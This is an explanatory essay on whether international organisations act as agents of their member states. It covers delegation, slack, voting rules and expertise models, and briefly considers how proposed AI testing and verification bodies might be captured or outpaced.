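# Do international organisations act as their member states' agents, and would AI verification bodies?

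## What does it mean to call an international organisation its members' agent?

An international organisation is a standing body that governments create by agreement, with written rules, regular meetings and its own staff. The World Bank lends money for development, the World Trade Organization (WTO) gives governments a place to negotiate over trade and settle disputes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) puts the number of intergovernmental organisations at 199 in 1970 and 354 in 2005.

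Political scientists often describe an international organisation as the agent of its members, meaning that it acts for the member governments under authority that those governments gave and can take back. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, cite critics who regard the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as runaway bureaucracies, and others who regard them as tools with which powerful countries exploit poor ones. Both complaints can be true at once, because staff who closely follow one large member will look obedient to that member and out of control to the others. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because some proposals would have governments set up international bodies to test AI systems, verify agreements about AI or assess the science.

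### The parts of an organisation

Most organisations share a basic structure. An assembly of all member governments meets infrequently and decides the most important matters. A smaller council, sometimes called a board, makes decisions between assembly meetings, and the members usually elect at least some of the governments that sit on it. The secretariat consists of the permanent staff and their head, who may be called a director-general, secretary-general or president. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Food Programme, two United Nations bodies that work against hunger, had similar formal features when Lall compared them. Each had nearly every state as a member, an executive body on which about a quarter of the members sat for three-year terms, and around 4,000 full-time staff. Smaller organisations may lack some of these parts. The Private Infrastructure Development Group,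 which raises private investment for infrastructure in developing countries, had nine member states, fewer than fifty staff and no separate executive body.

The word "agent" normally refers to the secretariat. Governments sit in the assembly and the council, so decisions there are made by the governments themselves, or by enough of them to carry a vote. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation from pooling. Delegation is a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body, chiefly the secretariat. Pooling is joint decision-making among the governments, in which each gives up some of its power to block. Following the political scientist David Lake, they point out that a government that delegates risks having staff pursue their own agenda, while one that pools risks being outvoted.

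Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on the formal rules in force in 2010. They measured delegation by counting the matters on which a secretariat can take the initiative, such as drafting the budget or proposing policy. They measured pooling by how far governments decide by majority and bind themselves without ratifying the result afterwards. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, decides its budget and regulations by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly support committees of governments. In the Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, the secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take members to the bloc's court, but the governments have kept their vetoes. When a government loses a vote on shipping rules, other governments have outvoted it,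 so the defeat is no reason to call the staff disobedient.

At the WTO the line is harder to draw. Trade ministers usually meet every two years. Between meetings, their ambassadors in Geneva sit in the General Council, chair the committees and run the negotiations. Elsig (2010), in *The World Trade Organization at work*, calls these ambassadors "proximate principals" because they are agents of the ministers at home and also principals of the Director-General and the staff. When ministers agreed to create the WTO, they did not clearly define the jobs of the Director-General and the staff, and left that to the ambassadors. Elsig warns that anyone who studies only the civil servants will misread how the organisation performs, since its members are part of it when they make rules and outside it when they apply them. That is a fair warning about performance, but the narrow usage still works better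 for the question of agency, because if the ambassadors counted as part of the agent, a quarrel between two governments would look like disobedience by the staff.

### Delegation and slack

Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on behalf of a principal. The grant is limited in time or scope, and an actor counts as a principal only if it can give the authority and take it back. In their example, the US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that power alone does not make it the president's principal. If Congress authorises the president to design environmental regulations and can later withdraw that authority, it is the president's principal for those regulations.

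This definition excludes actors that only have influence. Hawkins and colleagues expect companies, pressure groups and newspapers to lobby the principals and to try to influence the agent directly, but these actors did not grant the agent its authority and cannot revoke it. Some economists use the term more broadly, whenever one actor can affect another's incentives. Hawkins and colleagues object that almost everyone would then be everyone else's principal, and that researchers would struggle to derive claims that evidence could refute.

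An agent may disobey its principal. Slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways its principal does not want, and it takes two main forms. Shirking means putting in too little effort, as when an inspector skips a remote site to save himself the journey. Slippage means moving policy away from what the principal prefers and towards what the agent prefers, as when an inspector visits the site but softens the report because she believes in quiet diplomacy. An agent that does this need not be selfish. Hawkins and colleagues say the approach suits altruistic actors as well as egoistic ones, so unwanted independent action counts as slack whether or not it is good.

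They also distinguish discretion from autonomy, words that are often interchangeable in everyday speech. Discretion is leeway that the principal grants on purpose, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principal has set up its means of control. In their example, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. The chapter uses this claim about the inspectors as an illustration and does not test it. The example still shows why a generous founding text is weak evidence of independence. The autonomy an organisation has under its rules (formal autonomy) can differ a good deal from the autonomy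 it has in practice (actual autonomy).

A government is one link in a chain that runs from citizens to an organisation's staff. Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025), in *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, review research on how domestic political institutions turn citizens' preferences into the positions that a government takes towards and within an organisation. The chain then runs from the government to its delegate in the council, to the head of the secretariat, and to the people who write the reports or visit the sites. Wishes can change at each link; Elsig's ambassadors, for instance, filter the interests they pass on. A member of staff can therefore follow every instruction and still do something that most voters in the member countries would reject. Under the strict definition, the chain starts with the government if citizens cannot vote it out.

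Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, treat both these long chains and "common agency", in which one agent serves several principals, as persistent difficulties in studying organisations. Governments form a collective principal when they must reach a joint decision before they can instruct the agent, as when a council votes. They are multiple principals when each can instruct, pay or punish the agent separately. Many organisations combine the two. A member that pays its share of the common budget is part of a collective principal, but if it also finances a particular programme on its own terms and can withdraw the money, it is a principal in its own right for that programme.

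### Present wishes, the mandate and the problem

An observer needs a standard to judge whether staff are doing what they should. Discussions of international organisations often conflate what the members want now, what the mandate (the purposes written into the founding agreement) prescribes, and what would deal with the problem that led governments to set up the organisation. These can differ widely, as an invented case shows.

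Suppose a hundred governments have banned a dangerous material and created an inspectorate to check on one another. Inspectors find traces of the material at a factory that its government never declared. The founding agreement requires the director to report any suspected breach to the council at once. The member that contributes most to the budget is about to sign a treaty with the factory's government, and its ambassador asks the director to withhold the finding for three months. The inspectors want to make a second visit within the week, before anyone outside the inspectorate knows, because they fear the factory's managers will move the material as soon as they hear of a report. Following the mandate would mean reporting today, following the funder's wishes would mean waiting three months, and serving the purpose of securing the material would mean waiting until next week.

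If the director waits three months, a researcher who considers only the funder's wishes will conclude that the director is a faithful agent, while a lawyer who applies the founding agreement will conclude that the director has breached a duty. If the director reports today, the funder will complain of slack. Whether the complaint is justified depends on the funder's standing. If the funder only pays a share of the common budget, its only right as a principal is its vote in the council, and its request is an attempt at influence. If it finances the inspections separately and can stop them, it has a stronger claim to be a principal, although the other governments still have claims of their own.

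Members' present wishes and the mandate often diverge simply because time passes. Lall argues that governments have good reason to agree on common aims before they found an organisation, since each expects to gain, and that later events give them reason to use it for national ends. The funder in the example agreed to prompt reporting when none of its own partners was under suspicion. Some governments may never have cared much about the stated purpose. Gutner and Thompson (2010), in *The politics of IO performance*, distinguish an organisation's official goals from the operative goals that guide its work, and note that a member may not mind if the organisation fails at one kind of goal, provided the member gets what it wants from the other.

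The mandate is often too vague to use as a standard, although it looks like the firmest of the three. Gutner and Thompson point out that an outsider can start assessing a company from its financial statement, whereas the World Bank's major goal is a world free of poverty. Elsig considers the aims set out in trade agreements too ambitious and too ambiguous to measure an organisation against. The opening text of the 1947 trade treaty aims at higher living standards, full employment and rising incomes, and that of the 1994 agreement that created the WTO adds sustainable development and special attention to developing countries. An inspectorate that must report by a set date is easier to hold to its mandate than a trade organisation or a development bank.

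Research on environmental agreements has tended to judge them by their effect on the problem they address. Gutner and Thompson describe two ways to do this, which are to compare the present state of affairs with what would have happened without the agreement, or with the best outcome anyone could have achieved. Neither comparison is much use for judging an organisation's staff, because several organisations, treaties and private groups usually work on the same problem, and some problems are too hard for any of them. A more modest test is whether an organisation's decisions follow the problem as it grows or shrinks. *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (2023) applies this test to eight organisations and the armed conflicts of 1980 to 2015, and compares the severity of a conflict with two rival explanations for the organisations' decisions, dependence and differences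 in power. Responsiveness in this sense is the degree to which an organisation's output changes when a specified factor changes, and the term means very little unless that factor is named.

### Which members?

"What the members want" is ambiguous because members disagree. Gutner and Thompson call this the "eye of the beholder" problem and note, for example, that whaling and non-whaling countries hold opposite opinions of the International Whaling Commission's performance. In the invented inspectorate, the government with the undeclared factory is also a member. If responsiveness meant doing only what all members want, the director could never report a breach by any of them. A majority of the hundred members might want the report today, while the most powerful member wants it in three months. A director who delays is responsive to that member but not to the majority, and describing this simply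 as "member control" would miss the difference.

Voting rules give a first indication of whose wishes should count. Under consensus, which the Economic Community of West African States uses for all decisions, any government can block a proposal. Simple majority with equal votes, as in the International Maritime Organization, favours the position most governments hold. The World Bank and the IMF give some members more votes than others, and the IAEA reserves seats on its board for ten leading nuclear countries, according to Hooghe and Marks. But these rules apply only to councils, and a powerful member can also contact the director directly. When that member and the majority want the same thing, a single decision cannot show which of them the staff followed, so claims about responsiveness are hard to test.

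### Three tasks for an AI body

An AI testing body would test systems, before or after release, to find out what they can do and how they behave when someone tries to misuse them. Depending on its mandate, it would report the results to governments, the developers or the public.

An AI verification body would check whether the parties to an AI agreement keep to it, for instance whether a country's data centres stay within a limit on computing power. Its staff would need access to sites and records, and perhaps the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections that one party requests because it suspects another of a breach.

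A scientific assessment body would publish reports for governments in which a panel judges what the evidence shows about AI's abilities and dangers. The panel would weigh existing studies and would not need to inspect anyone.

The question of whose agent each body was would matter most for verification. A government accepts limits on its own AI work because it expects to learn whether its rivals respect theirs, and it would have little reason to trust a clean report on a rival if that rival, or the rival's ally, could get a finding withheld. For a testing body, the problem would begin earlier, with access. The most capable systems belong to companies in a few countries, and these companies and their home governments would hesitate to open a system to testers who might answer to a competitor. Even if the testers depended on the companies for access, the companies would not be principals on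 the strict definition. They would be third parties with strong reasons to lobby both the governments and the staff. An assessment panel has no access to lose, so any pressure would concern the choice of authors and the wording. A small country without researchers to redo the work would want to know which governments could soften a sentence.

An AI verification body's mandate could also become outdated quickly. Its founding agreement might set a limit in terms of computing power, and developers might then learn to build equally dangerous systems with less. Staff who followed the agreement to the letter would keep checking the wrong machines. Lowering the limit on their own initiative would serve the agreement's purpose, but the theory would class it as slack if the members had not wanted the change.

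## Why would an organisation do what its members want, and which members?

Most explanations of why an international organisation would follow its members begin with the governments. Realists think organisations have no power of their own and so reflect the interests of the strongest countries. Functionalists think governments create organisations because they expect to benefit from them. Rational-design theorists, who take a related approach, explain an organisation's rules by the problems its members faced. Principal-agent theorists study what governments can do if the organisation's secretariat disobeys them.

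### Realism

Realists assume that no authority exists above states. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) adds that states have some means of attacking one another, can never be certain of one another's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that each state fears the others, relies on itself and tries to gain power relative to its rivals. States still cooperate, but each worries that the other side will cheat or gain more from the deal.

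Organisations carry little weight in such a world. Mearsheimer accepts that they have staff and budgets, but points out that states must choose to obey the rules. He argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. His example is NATO, the Western military alliance, which he describes as an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat. After the Soviet collapse, he reports, realists expected NATO either to disappear or to take a new form that matched the new distribution of power. NATO has since admitted many of the Soviet Union's former allies. A realist can count that as a new form, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

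Mearsheimer asked whether institutions prevent war and says almost nothing about secretariats, but his argument implies that their staff would follow the strongest members, because those members could ignore the organisation or leave it. Voting rules would matter little. If power shifted from one country to another, the organisation's output should shift with it, whatever the founding agreement prescribed.

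Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked why governments would then invest in institutions at all. Mearsheimer answered that an ideological hostility to realism blinds American policymakers, which Keohane and Martin found hard to accept. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), agree with realists that states rarely let institutions become significant independent actors, but think realists exaggerate this important point. Governments fight over the design of institutions because the design affects outcomes, and they cannot quickly change it when power shifts. Japan and Germany still have modest roles in the United Nations because they have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to keep them off the Security Council. This is good evidence that rules can outlast the distribution of power that produced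 them, although here the rules have preserved the position of countries that were powerful at the founding.

### Functionalism and rational design

Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepts that governments are self-interested but argues that they can still have good reasons to build institutions. He borrows George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, where buyers cannot reliably tell good cars from bad ones and so offer less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and trades that would have suited both sides never happen. A dealer with a reputation to protect can solve the problem, because buyers will pay more for a car the dealer vouches for. Governments can likewise miss agreements that would benefit all of them, because information is poor and bargaining is difficult. An institution that eases these problems makes the agreements possible.

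Keohane calls this a functional explanation, one that accounts for an institution by its effects. Governments founded the International Energy Agency, for instance, because they expected it to make their oil supplies more secure and to strengthen alliances centred on the United States. On this view, an organisation serves its members because they designed it to. The account concerns what the founders wanted when they signed, which is closer to the mandate than to what members want today.

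Keohane also warns against misusing the argument. An institution may perform a useful function but have arisen for another reason, and a different institution might have done the job as well or better. In a competitive market, firms that perform badly go out of business, so an economist can infer that the survivors do something right. States rarely disappear, so the same inference does not work in world politics. He concludes that the explanation holds only if the founders anticipated the institution's effects. A researcher therefore needs evidence of what the founders expected, and cannot infer it from what the organisation does now.

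Koremenos and her co-authors extended this reasoning to the details of design. They presume that states use institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. They try to explain five features of an institution: who may join, which issues it covers, how far it centralises tasks, how members control it and how flexible its arrangements are. Their explanation draws on disputes over how to share the gains, the number of parties, the need for enforcement, and uncertainty. They also require rules to be "incentive compatible", meaning that the parties have reason to follow them. An agreement that relies on members to punish a cheat works only if those members gain by punishing.

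Members can also respond to a disappointing organisation by moving an issue to another one, which avoids the need to discipline the first organisation's staff. The World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the obvious place to set rules on patents, but according to Koremenos and colleagues, the countries that generate most patents moved the issue to the WTO because it offered better enforcement. Only governments with enough influence to bring others along can do this, so the option favours large members.

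The approach has had mixed results. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) report that case studies strongly supported their conjectures in general, especially those on flexibility and centralisation. The findings on scope were inconclusive, and those on membership suggested that the theory needed reworking. Hooghe and Marks think the case studies did little to confirm the conjecture that large memberships produce more centralisation and less control for each member. Their own comparison of 72 organisations fits this conjecture better, since those with many members tended to delegate more to staff and to decide more by majority. All these findings are about how governments write rules, so they do not show what staff do once the rules are in force.

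### The tools of control

Hawkins and colleagues use principal-agent theory to describe how governments choose how much discretion to give the organisations that act as their agents, then add ways to screen, monitor and punish them. They conclude that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within them. In practice, governments have six main tools for controlling these organisations, and each has a weakness.

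Governments can give an organisation detailed rules instead of broad goals. These make disobedience easy to recognise, but they also stop staff from adapting when circumstances change. For example, an inspectorate told to visit listed sites once a year cannot follow a lead to an unlisted site.

Reporting obliges staff to show members what they are doing. Staff write the reports themselves, so the value of reporting depends on whether readers can check what they say. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, a 2026 draft by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, gives the example of the World Bank, whose project teams publish long assessments of each proposed loan. It relies on a standard result in economics that if readers can later verify what staff tell them, they will treat silence as a sign of bad news, so staff do better to disclose. That argument is weaker for an inspectorate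 whose findings are secret.

If governments appoint a director who already wants what they want, they have less need to watch him or her afterwards. But members with different aims want different directors, and if each can block an appointment, they may settle for somebody bland or leave the post empty. A government can also use this power to stop an organisation from working, as the United States did when it disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking new appointments to it.

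Members can also have another body check the secretariat's work. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews projects after completion, and Malis and colleagues argue that this gives project teams more reason to be honest at the start. Courts, auditors and rival organisations can do similar work. But the checkers are agents too, and somebody appoints and pays them. If one powerful member has influence over both the secretariat and its auditor, the auditor's check adds little.

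Members can punish an organisation after the event by cutting its budget. A large contributor can withhold its money alone, which makes the threat easy to carry out, but the cut also affects work that the contributor values and staff who did nothing wrong. Dismissal is more precise because it removes the person responsible, but it usually reaches only the head of the secretariat, so the staff who wrote the offending report may keep their jobs. It also requires the members to decide together.

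All of this supervision takes money and attention, and Hawkins and colleagues count the expense as part of what governments lose by delegating. In their research review, *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, Dreher and Lang (2016) explain why governments are likely to supervise too little. A government that monitors an organisation uses its own money and attention but shares the benefit with every other member. When it wants a particular favour, such as a loan for an ally, it keeps most of the benefit and so has more reason to act. Members can therefore neglect routine supervision and still interfere energetically in the few decisions that matter to them.

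### When does obedience pay?

Suppose a secretariat gains something by departing from its instructions and suffers a penalty if its principals discover this and act. If it cares only about these consequences, it will comply when

gain from deviating < chance of detection × penalty.

If staff gain 3 by deviating and the penalty is 10, the chance of detection must be above 0.3 to deter them. At a chance of 0.2, the expected penalty is only 2, which is less than the gain. If the gain were 8, the chance would have to be above 0.8. These figures assume that staff keep the gain even when caught. If they lost it, a chance above about 0.23 would be enough to deter them when the gain is 3.

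The formula also treats detection and punishment as one event, but in an international organisation they are usually separate. Suppose members notice the deviation half the time, and the council then agrees to punish it in 40 per cent of those cases. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so staff will deviate. The council could restore obedience by watching more closely, raising the penalty above 15, or making it easier to agree on punishment. The last change may be the hardest, because some governments may have liked what the staff did. If a director softens a report on one country, for example, that country's government has a reason to oppose punishment in the council.

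The calculation is useful for comparing arrangements, although its units are arbitrary and nobody can measure a director's gain from quiet diplomacy on such a scale. It also shows why a lack of dismissals proves little by itself, since there may be none whether a secretariat fears dismissal or knows it will never happen.

### What staff can get past a council

Voting rules affect how far staff can go even when members see everything. In a simple example, possible policies lie on a line from 0 (lax inspection) to 10 (strict inspection), and each government prefers whatever is closest to its own position. The existing rule is at 1, and the pivotal member, whose vote decides whether a proposal passes, is at 4. Staff control the agenda, meaning that only they can make proposals and the council must accept or reject them unchanged.

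The pivotal member is 3 away from the existing rule, so it will accept any proposal up to 3 away on the other side. Staff can therefore get anything up to 7. (The member is indifferent at exactly 7, and the example assumes that it accepts.) Staff can get 6 if they want it, but must settle for 7 if they want 10. If the council could amend the proposal, the pivotal member would move it to 4.

The more the pivotal member dislikes the existing rule, the more staff gain from controlling the agenda. If the existing rule were at 3, staff could not get a rule beyond 5.

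When staff have the power to decide, members who dislike a decision must find the votes to reverse it. If three members' preferred policies are at 2, 5 and 9 on a scale, and a reversal needs unanimity, they cannot reverse any staff decision between 2 and 9. If staff choose 8, for example, the members at 2 and 5 would like to lower it, but the member at 9 would refuse. If staff choose 1, all three members would prefer 2 and would vote to reverse the decision.

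Under majority rule, only a decision at 5 is safe. The members at 2 and 5 can together pull a decision at 8 down to 5, and those at 5 and 9 can together raise a decision at 3. If the member at 9 also has a veto, every decision from 5 to 9 is safe. One government's veto therefore protects staff only if they lean in that government's direction.

Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with many tasks tend to delegate more to their staff, while their members are less willing to give up national vetoes. In the example, that combination makes a secretariat hard to overrule. But the delegation they measured is largely the right to make proposals. When staff can only propose, a unanimity rule weakens them, because any member can block a change in policy. A designer therefore has to consider what happens when members are deadlocked. Deadlock favours the inspectors if their report goes out unless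 all members object, but it favours the country under suspicion if the report needs every member's approval.

### Joint control and separate deals

The three governments in the example form a collective principal. Their joint wishes depend on the voting rule and on which government is pivotal under it, and are not an average of what each wants.

Members with more votes may have more say even when nobody votes. The boards of the World Bank and the IMF usually decide by consensus, but the chair keeps an informal tally of the votes that each speaker commands, according to studies that Malis and colleagues cite. The IMF's rules require the chair to ascertain "the sense of the meeting", which an internal study explains as a position with enough votes to pass if the question were put to a vote. As of March 2026 the United States had about 16 per cent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending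 arm, while Britain and France each had less than 4 per cent.

Randall Stone, a political scientist who studies the IMF, thinks that even weighted votes don't fully show which members have influence. As Malis and colleagues summarise his 2011 book, formal rules that set out consensual procedures for all members operate alongside informal rules that give powerful countries exceptional access. Dreher and Lang report his finding that the United States and other powerful members intervene in the design of IMF programmes when their stakes are high.

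The mechanism depends partly on who has information. In earlier work, Stone described IMF staff who keep the American members of the board well informed during negotiations with a borrower. The staff do not tell other members the minimum terms they would accept from the borrower, because a leak would weaken their bargaining position. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but the arrangement also allows the United States to intervene before a proposal reaches the board, and makes it hard for other governments to tell whether it did. Minutes and voting records would not settle the matter, because much of the influence is exerted before the board meets.

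Unlike realism, Stone's account holds that powerful countries accept ordinary procedures most of the time and intervene only on the issues they care about most. Dreher and Lang describe research on the UN's environment programme that explains this bargain. Fair formal rules give an organisation legitimacy, while its opacity lets powerful countries influence what it does. A secretariat in such an arrangement could serve the whole membership in nine decisions and one member in the tenth, and an average over all ten would hide the exception.

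Money can divide the members more openly. Governments may earmark money, giving it for a purpose they choose. The political scientist Erin Graham argued in 2015 that earmarking replaces joint control with separate deals between the organisation and individual donors. The donors then become multiple principals. The council may still approve the overall programme, but it has little say over work that one government has ordered and paid for.

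The deterrence sum shows why a secretariat would listen to such a donor. A council that notices half of all deviations and agrees to punish 40 per cent of those needs a penalty above 15 to outweigh a gain of 3. A donor that notices just as often can withdraw its own money without persuading anyone, so it needs a penalty just above 6. Even a moderately generous donor may therefore have more effect on staff than a council with much larger formal powers. The effect on the organisation as a whole is less clear when there are several donors. They may want incompatible things, and staff can sometimes refuse one donor because another will pay, which they cannot do when a single donor dominates.

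### Expertise against influence

Malis and colleagues ask what happens to a dominant member's influence when the staff become better at their jobs. Their model includes a secretariat, a dominant member (the "hegemon", with the United States in mind) and many other governments that contribute money. They leave out borrowing countries because they think those countries' reasons for joining are obvious. They want to explain why countries such as Germany pay into a bank that another country can use for its own purposes.

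Each project in the model has a political value to the dominant member, which everyone can see, and a development value, which nobody knows exactly. All the players receive rough estimates of the development value. The more expert the secretariat is, the more precise its estimate. After seeing its estimate, the secretariat decides whether to recommend the project. If it does, it must disclose the estimate, and the governments then vote on the project by weighted majority. The dominant member has less than half the votes, so it can neither pass nor block a project alone.

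The players want different things. In the main version of the model the dominant member cares only about political value and its share of the cost. The others want a project's development value, plus any private benefit to themselves, to exceed the cost they bear. The secretariat cares about neither kind of value. It wants approved projects, because these expand its budget and activity. It gains ψ when a project wins approval, pays c to prepare it either way, and loses a further ρ in reputation if the members reject it. It therefore recommends a project only if

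chance of approval ≥ (c + ρ) / (ψ + ρ).

With c at 1, ρ at 2 and ψ at 4, the chance must be at least 3/6, or one half.

The dominant member's votes affect that chance. When it supports a project, fewer of the other members need to agree. The voting rule in the model gives these figures:

| Dominant member's vote share | Share of the other members' votes needed if it supports the project | Share needed if it opposes |
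|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |

The secretariat therefore sets a lower standard for projects that the dominant member likes, and recommends some that it would otherwise have dropped. It does this even though it has no political sympathies of its own. This is anticipation, in which staff adapt their work to what a powerful member would want without being told to. Projects that the dominant member backs have lower development value on average, even though that member does not want bad projects.

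The model also affects how to read voting records. To justify giving its dominant member no veto, Malis and colleagues cite a 1978 State Department report on more than 500 loans voted on in the development banks since January 1977. The United States voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and all of them went through. This shows that the United States lacked a veto, but it is weak evidence that the country lacked influence, because by Malis and colleagues' own reasoning, staff would have held back projects likely to fail without American support.

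Greater expertise in the secretariat reduces this influence. The other members give more weight to the secretariat's estimate when they know it is accurate, so a strong estimate can win their votes without the dominant member's help. If the estimate became perfect and private benefits were small, those members would back every project worth more than its cost, and the secretariat would recommend exactly those projects, regardless of politics.

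When the secretariat has little expertise, some improvement benefits the dominant member as well. A secretariat that can judge projects a little better is less afraid of rejection and recommends more of them, including some with political value. Past a certain point, more expertise hurts the dominant member. If the secretariat judges projects perfectly, the dominant member's average gain from a funded project is η(2τ − 1) − κ, where τ is the proportion of projects that help its friends, η is how much it cares about who benefits, and κ is its share of the cost. If half the projects help friends and half help rivals, the political gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the cost, and the dominant member would do better to stay outside the organisation.

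As the dominant member's vote share approaches one half, that member gets nearly everything it wants, staff have little reason to look for good projects, and the other members leave. The other members may still prefer it to have a fairly large share, especially when the staff are inexpert, because a secretariat that expects rejection proposes very little. The organisation survives only if both the dominant member's vote share and the staff's expertise stay within limits.

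The authors do not claim that all their assumptions are realistic. In an appendix, they let the dominant member care about development as well, and report the same basic results. The results depend more on the assumptions that staff may hold a project back but may not misstate what they know about it, and that governments may not trade support on one project for support on another. Vote trading would let a dominant member recover some of the influence it loses to expert staff.

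Malis and colleagues think the history of the World Bank and the IMF fits their account, since the American vote share fell over the decades while staff got better at judging projects. But they do not measure that expertise, and the share would have fallen anyway as other economies grew. They also offer the model as an explanation for recent withdrawals from international bodies, and mention the American departures from UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization, but none of those three mainly finances projects. The model best describes the World Bank, where the United States was still the largest shareholder in March 2026.

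## Why might an organisation depart from what its members want?

Malis and colleagues gave their secretariat a single motive, wanting projects approved. Real officials may also want larger budgets, trust their profession's methods, or feel they owe loyalty to someone other than governments. Researchers have proposed four explanations based on motives like these, and in two of them governments knowingly give up some control.

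### Budgets and influence

Roland Vaubel, in *Principal-agent problems in international organizations* (2006), treats voters as the ultimate principals and argues that organisations can depart from their wishes because a long chain runs from voters through parliament, government and council to the staff. Watching each link takes effort, and a single voter gains almost nothing from it. Staff can therefore pursue bigger budgets and more influence with little fear of being stopped. If a voter's complaint about waste had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of the four links, for example, only about 24 per cent of such complaints would reach the staff.

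Some of Vaubel's evidence comes from earlier work on the IMF. He reported that the Fund lent faster before reviews of its quotas, the member contributions that determine how much it can lend. He called this "hurry-up lending" and interpreted it as an attempt to show that the Fund needed more money. The timing fits his argument but does not prove the motive, because governments are also more likely to enlarge the Fund when many countries need loans.

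A dispute over AIDS work shows officials defending their own programmes. Johnson and Urpelainen, in a 2012 draft of *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2014), describe how the World Health Organization (WHO) started an AIDS programme in 1986 and raised $37 million for it the following year, on top of its regular budget. Five other bodies, including the World Bank and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, also set up programmes. Governments supported this at first. By 1993, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United States and other donors wanted to merge the six programmes into one new organisation, but officials at all six bodies opposed the merger.

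The officials stood to lose money, staff and control over their own part of the work. Johnson and Urpelainen think they resisted to protect these, but also because they wanted victims' needs, rather than funders' interests, to drive the response. Both motives led to the same resistance, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. The case does show that officials had wishes of their own, which nobody could have seen while governments were still happy to pay for six programmes.

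If Vaubel is right, organisations should try to grow even when their members do not want them to and the problem has not become worse, and they should succeed most often where supervision is weakest. A realist would expect them to grow only when it suited the strongest members.

### Rules, expertise and routine

Many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations, which a wish for growth does not explain. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), use this example to argue that officials care about more than budgets and turf. They also argue that principal-agent theory is incomplete, because it can predict conflict only once somebody has specified what the agent wants. Doctors and lawyers have a livelihood before any particular client arrives, so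 the client can guess at their interests. Governments create an international organisation and write its purposes, so it is less obvious where any separate aims would come from.

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Barnett and Finnemore argue that international organisations can depart from their members' wishes because they are bureaucracies. People accept a bureaucracy's decisions because officials apply impersonal rules and know things that others do not. Officials therefore gain influence when they appear not to be exercising it. UN peacekeeping officials, for instance, work hard to present themselves as neutral servants of the international community, because their authority depends on it. The World Bank has had more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, largely because governments respected its economists.

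This authority lets staff define the problems they work on. For example, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) affects who gets protection when it decides who counts as a refugee. Its officials came to regard refugees as powerless by definition, and so saw little need to consult them about whether they should go home. Such decisions can affect thousands of people without any government having requested them.

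The same rules and expertise can defeat the organisation's purpose. Staff follow routines because they usually work, and may keep following them when they do not. The UN came to treat an election as the sign that it had successfully rebuilt a country after war. Officials held elections despite evidence that they were premature, and in Bosnia the results ratified the ethnic division that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Staff can also apply a lesson where it does not fit. The UN envoy Yasushi Akashi had some success in Cambodia by avoiding force and the appearance of taking sides. His critics say he kept to the same principles in Bosnia, where force might have protected civilians in the UN's declared safe areas.

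Barnett and Finnemore's most detailed example is the return of refugees to their home countries. Before 1980, the UNHCR treated return as one of three lasting solutions, along with settlement in the country of refuge or in a third country. It insisted that return be safe and voluntary, since international law forbids sending refugees back to danger. Over the following years, officials increasingly weighed that principle against other aims, such as peace-building. Each exception made the next one easier, and forced returns became more common. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which exceptions to safety rules gradually became normal procedure. Staff who join later may not know that a practice was once considered dangerous.

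The evidence for this reading is fairly thin. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study that had examined the process inside an international organisation, and they relied partly on resolutions of the UNHCR's Executive Committee. Governments sit on that committee, so the resolutions also suggest that members approved of the change. A realist could argue that the agency gave governments what they wanted and harmed refugees by doing so.

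A disagreement inside the UNHCR is better evidence for the cultural explanation. Its Protection Division saw the agency as the refugees' lawyer and insisted on their legal rights. Its regional bureaus were more willing to risk refugees' return if it might help a peace agreement or satisfy member governments. Both answered to the same members under the same mandate, so a theory based only on governments would not predict this difference, whereas differences in professional training and daily work are a plausible explanation.

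Barnett and Finnemore call it a pathology when an organisation's own culture leads staff to undermine its stated mission. They judge staff by that mission, so a pathology may suit some of the members. They accept that outside pressure can produce similar failures, and quote Keohane's observation that organisations often adopt policies because they are too weak to refuse. Lall goes further and argues that states, not staff, are the main obstacle to good performance.

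Barnett and Finnemore predict that staff will apply similar remedies to dissimilar countries and keep using them after they fail, even when no powerful member benefits. This should happen more often where the mission is vague, staff hear little about their results, and one profession dominates. According to its critics, the World Bank met all three conditions for much of its history. But Barnett and Finnemore claim only that such behaviour is likely, so one organisation that learned from its mistakes would not refute them.

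### When officials design the next organisation

The donors who wanted a single AIDS organisation left its design to the officials who had fought the idea. Most principal-agent theorists would expect a principal to give less discretion to an agent who disagrees with it. Johnson and Urpelainen built a model to explain why governments sometimes delegate to such agents anyway.

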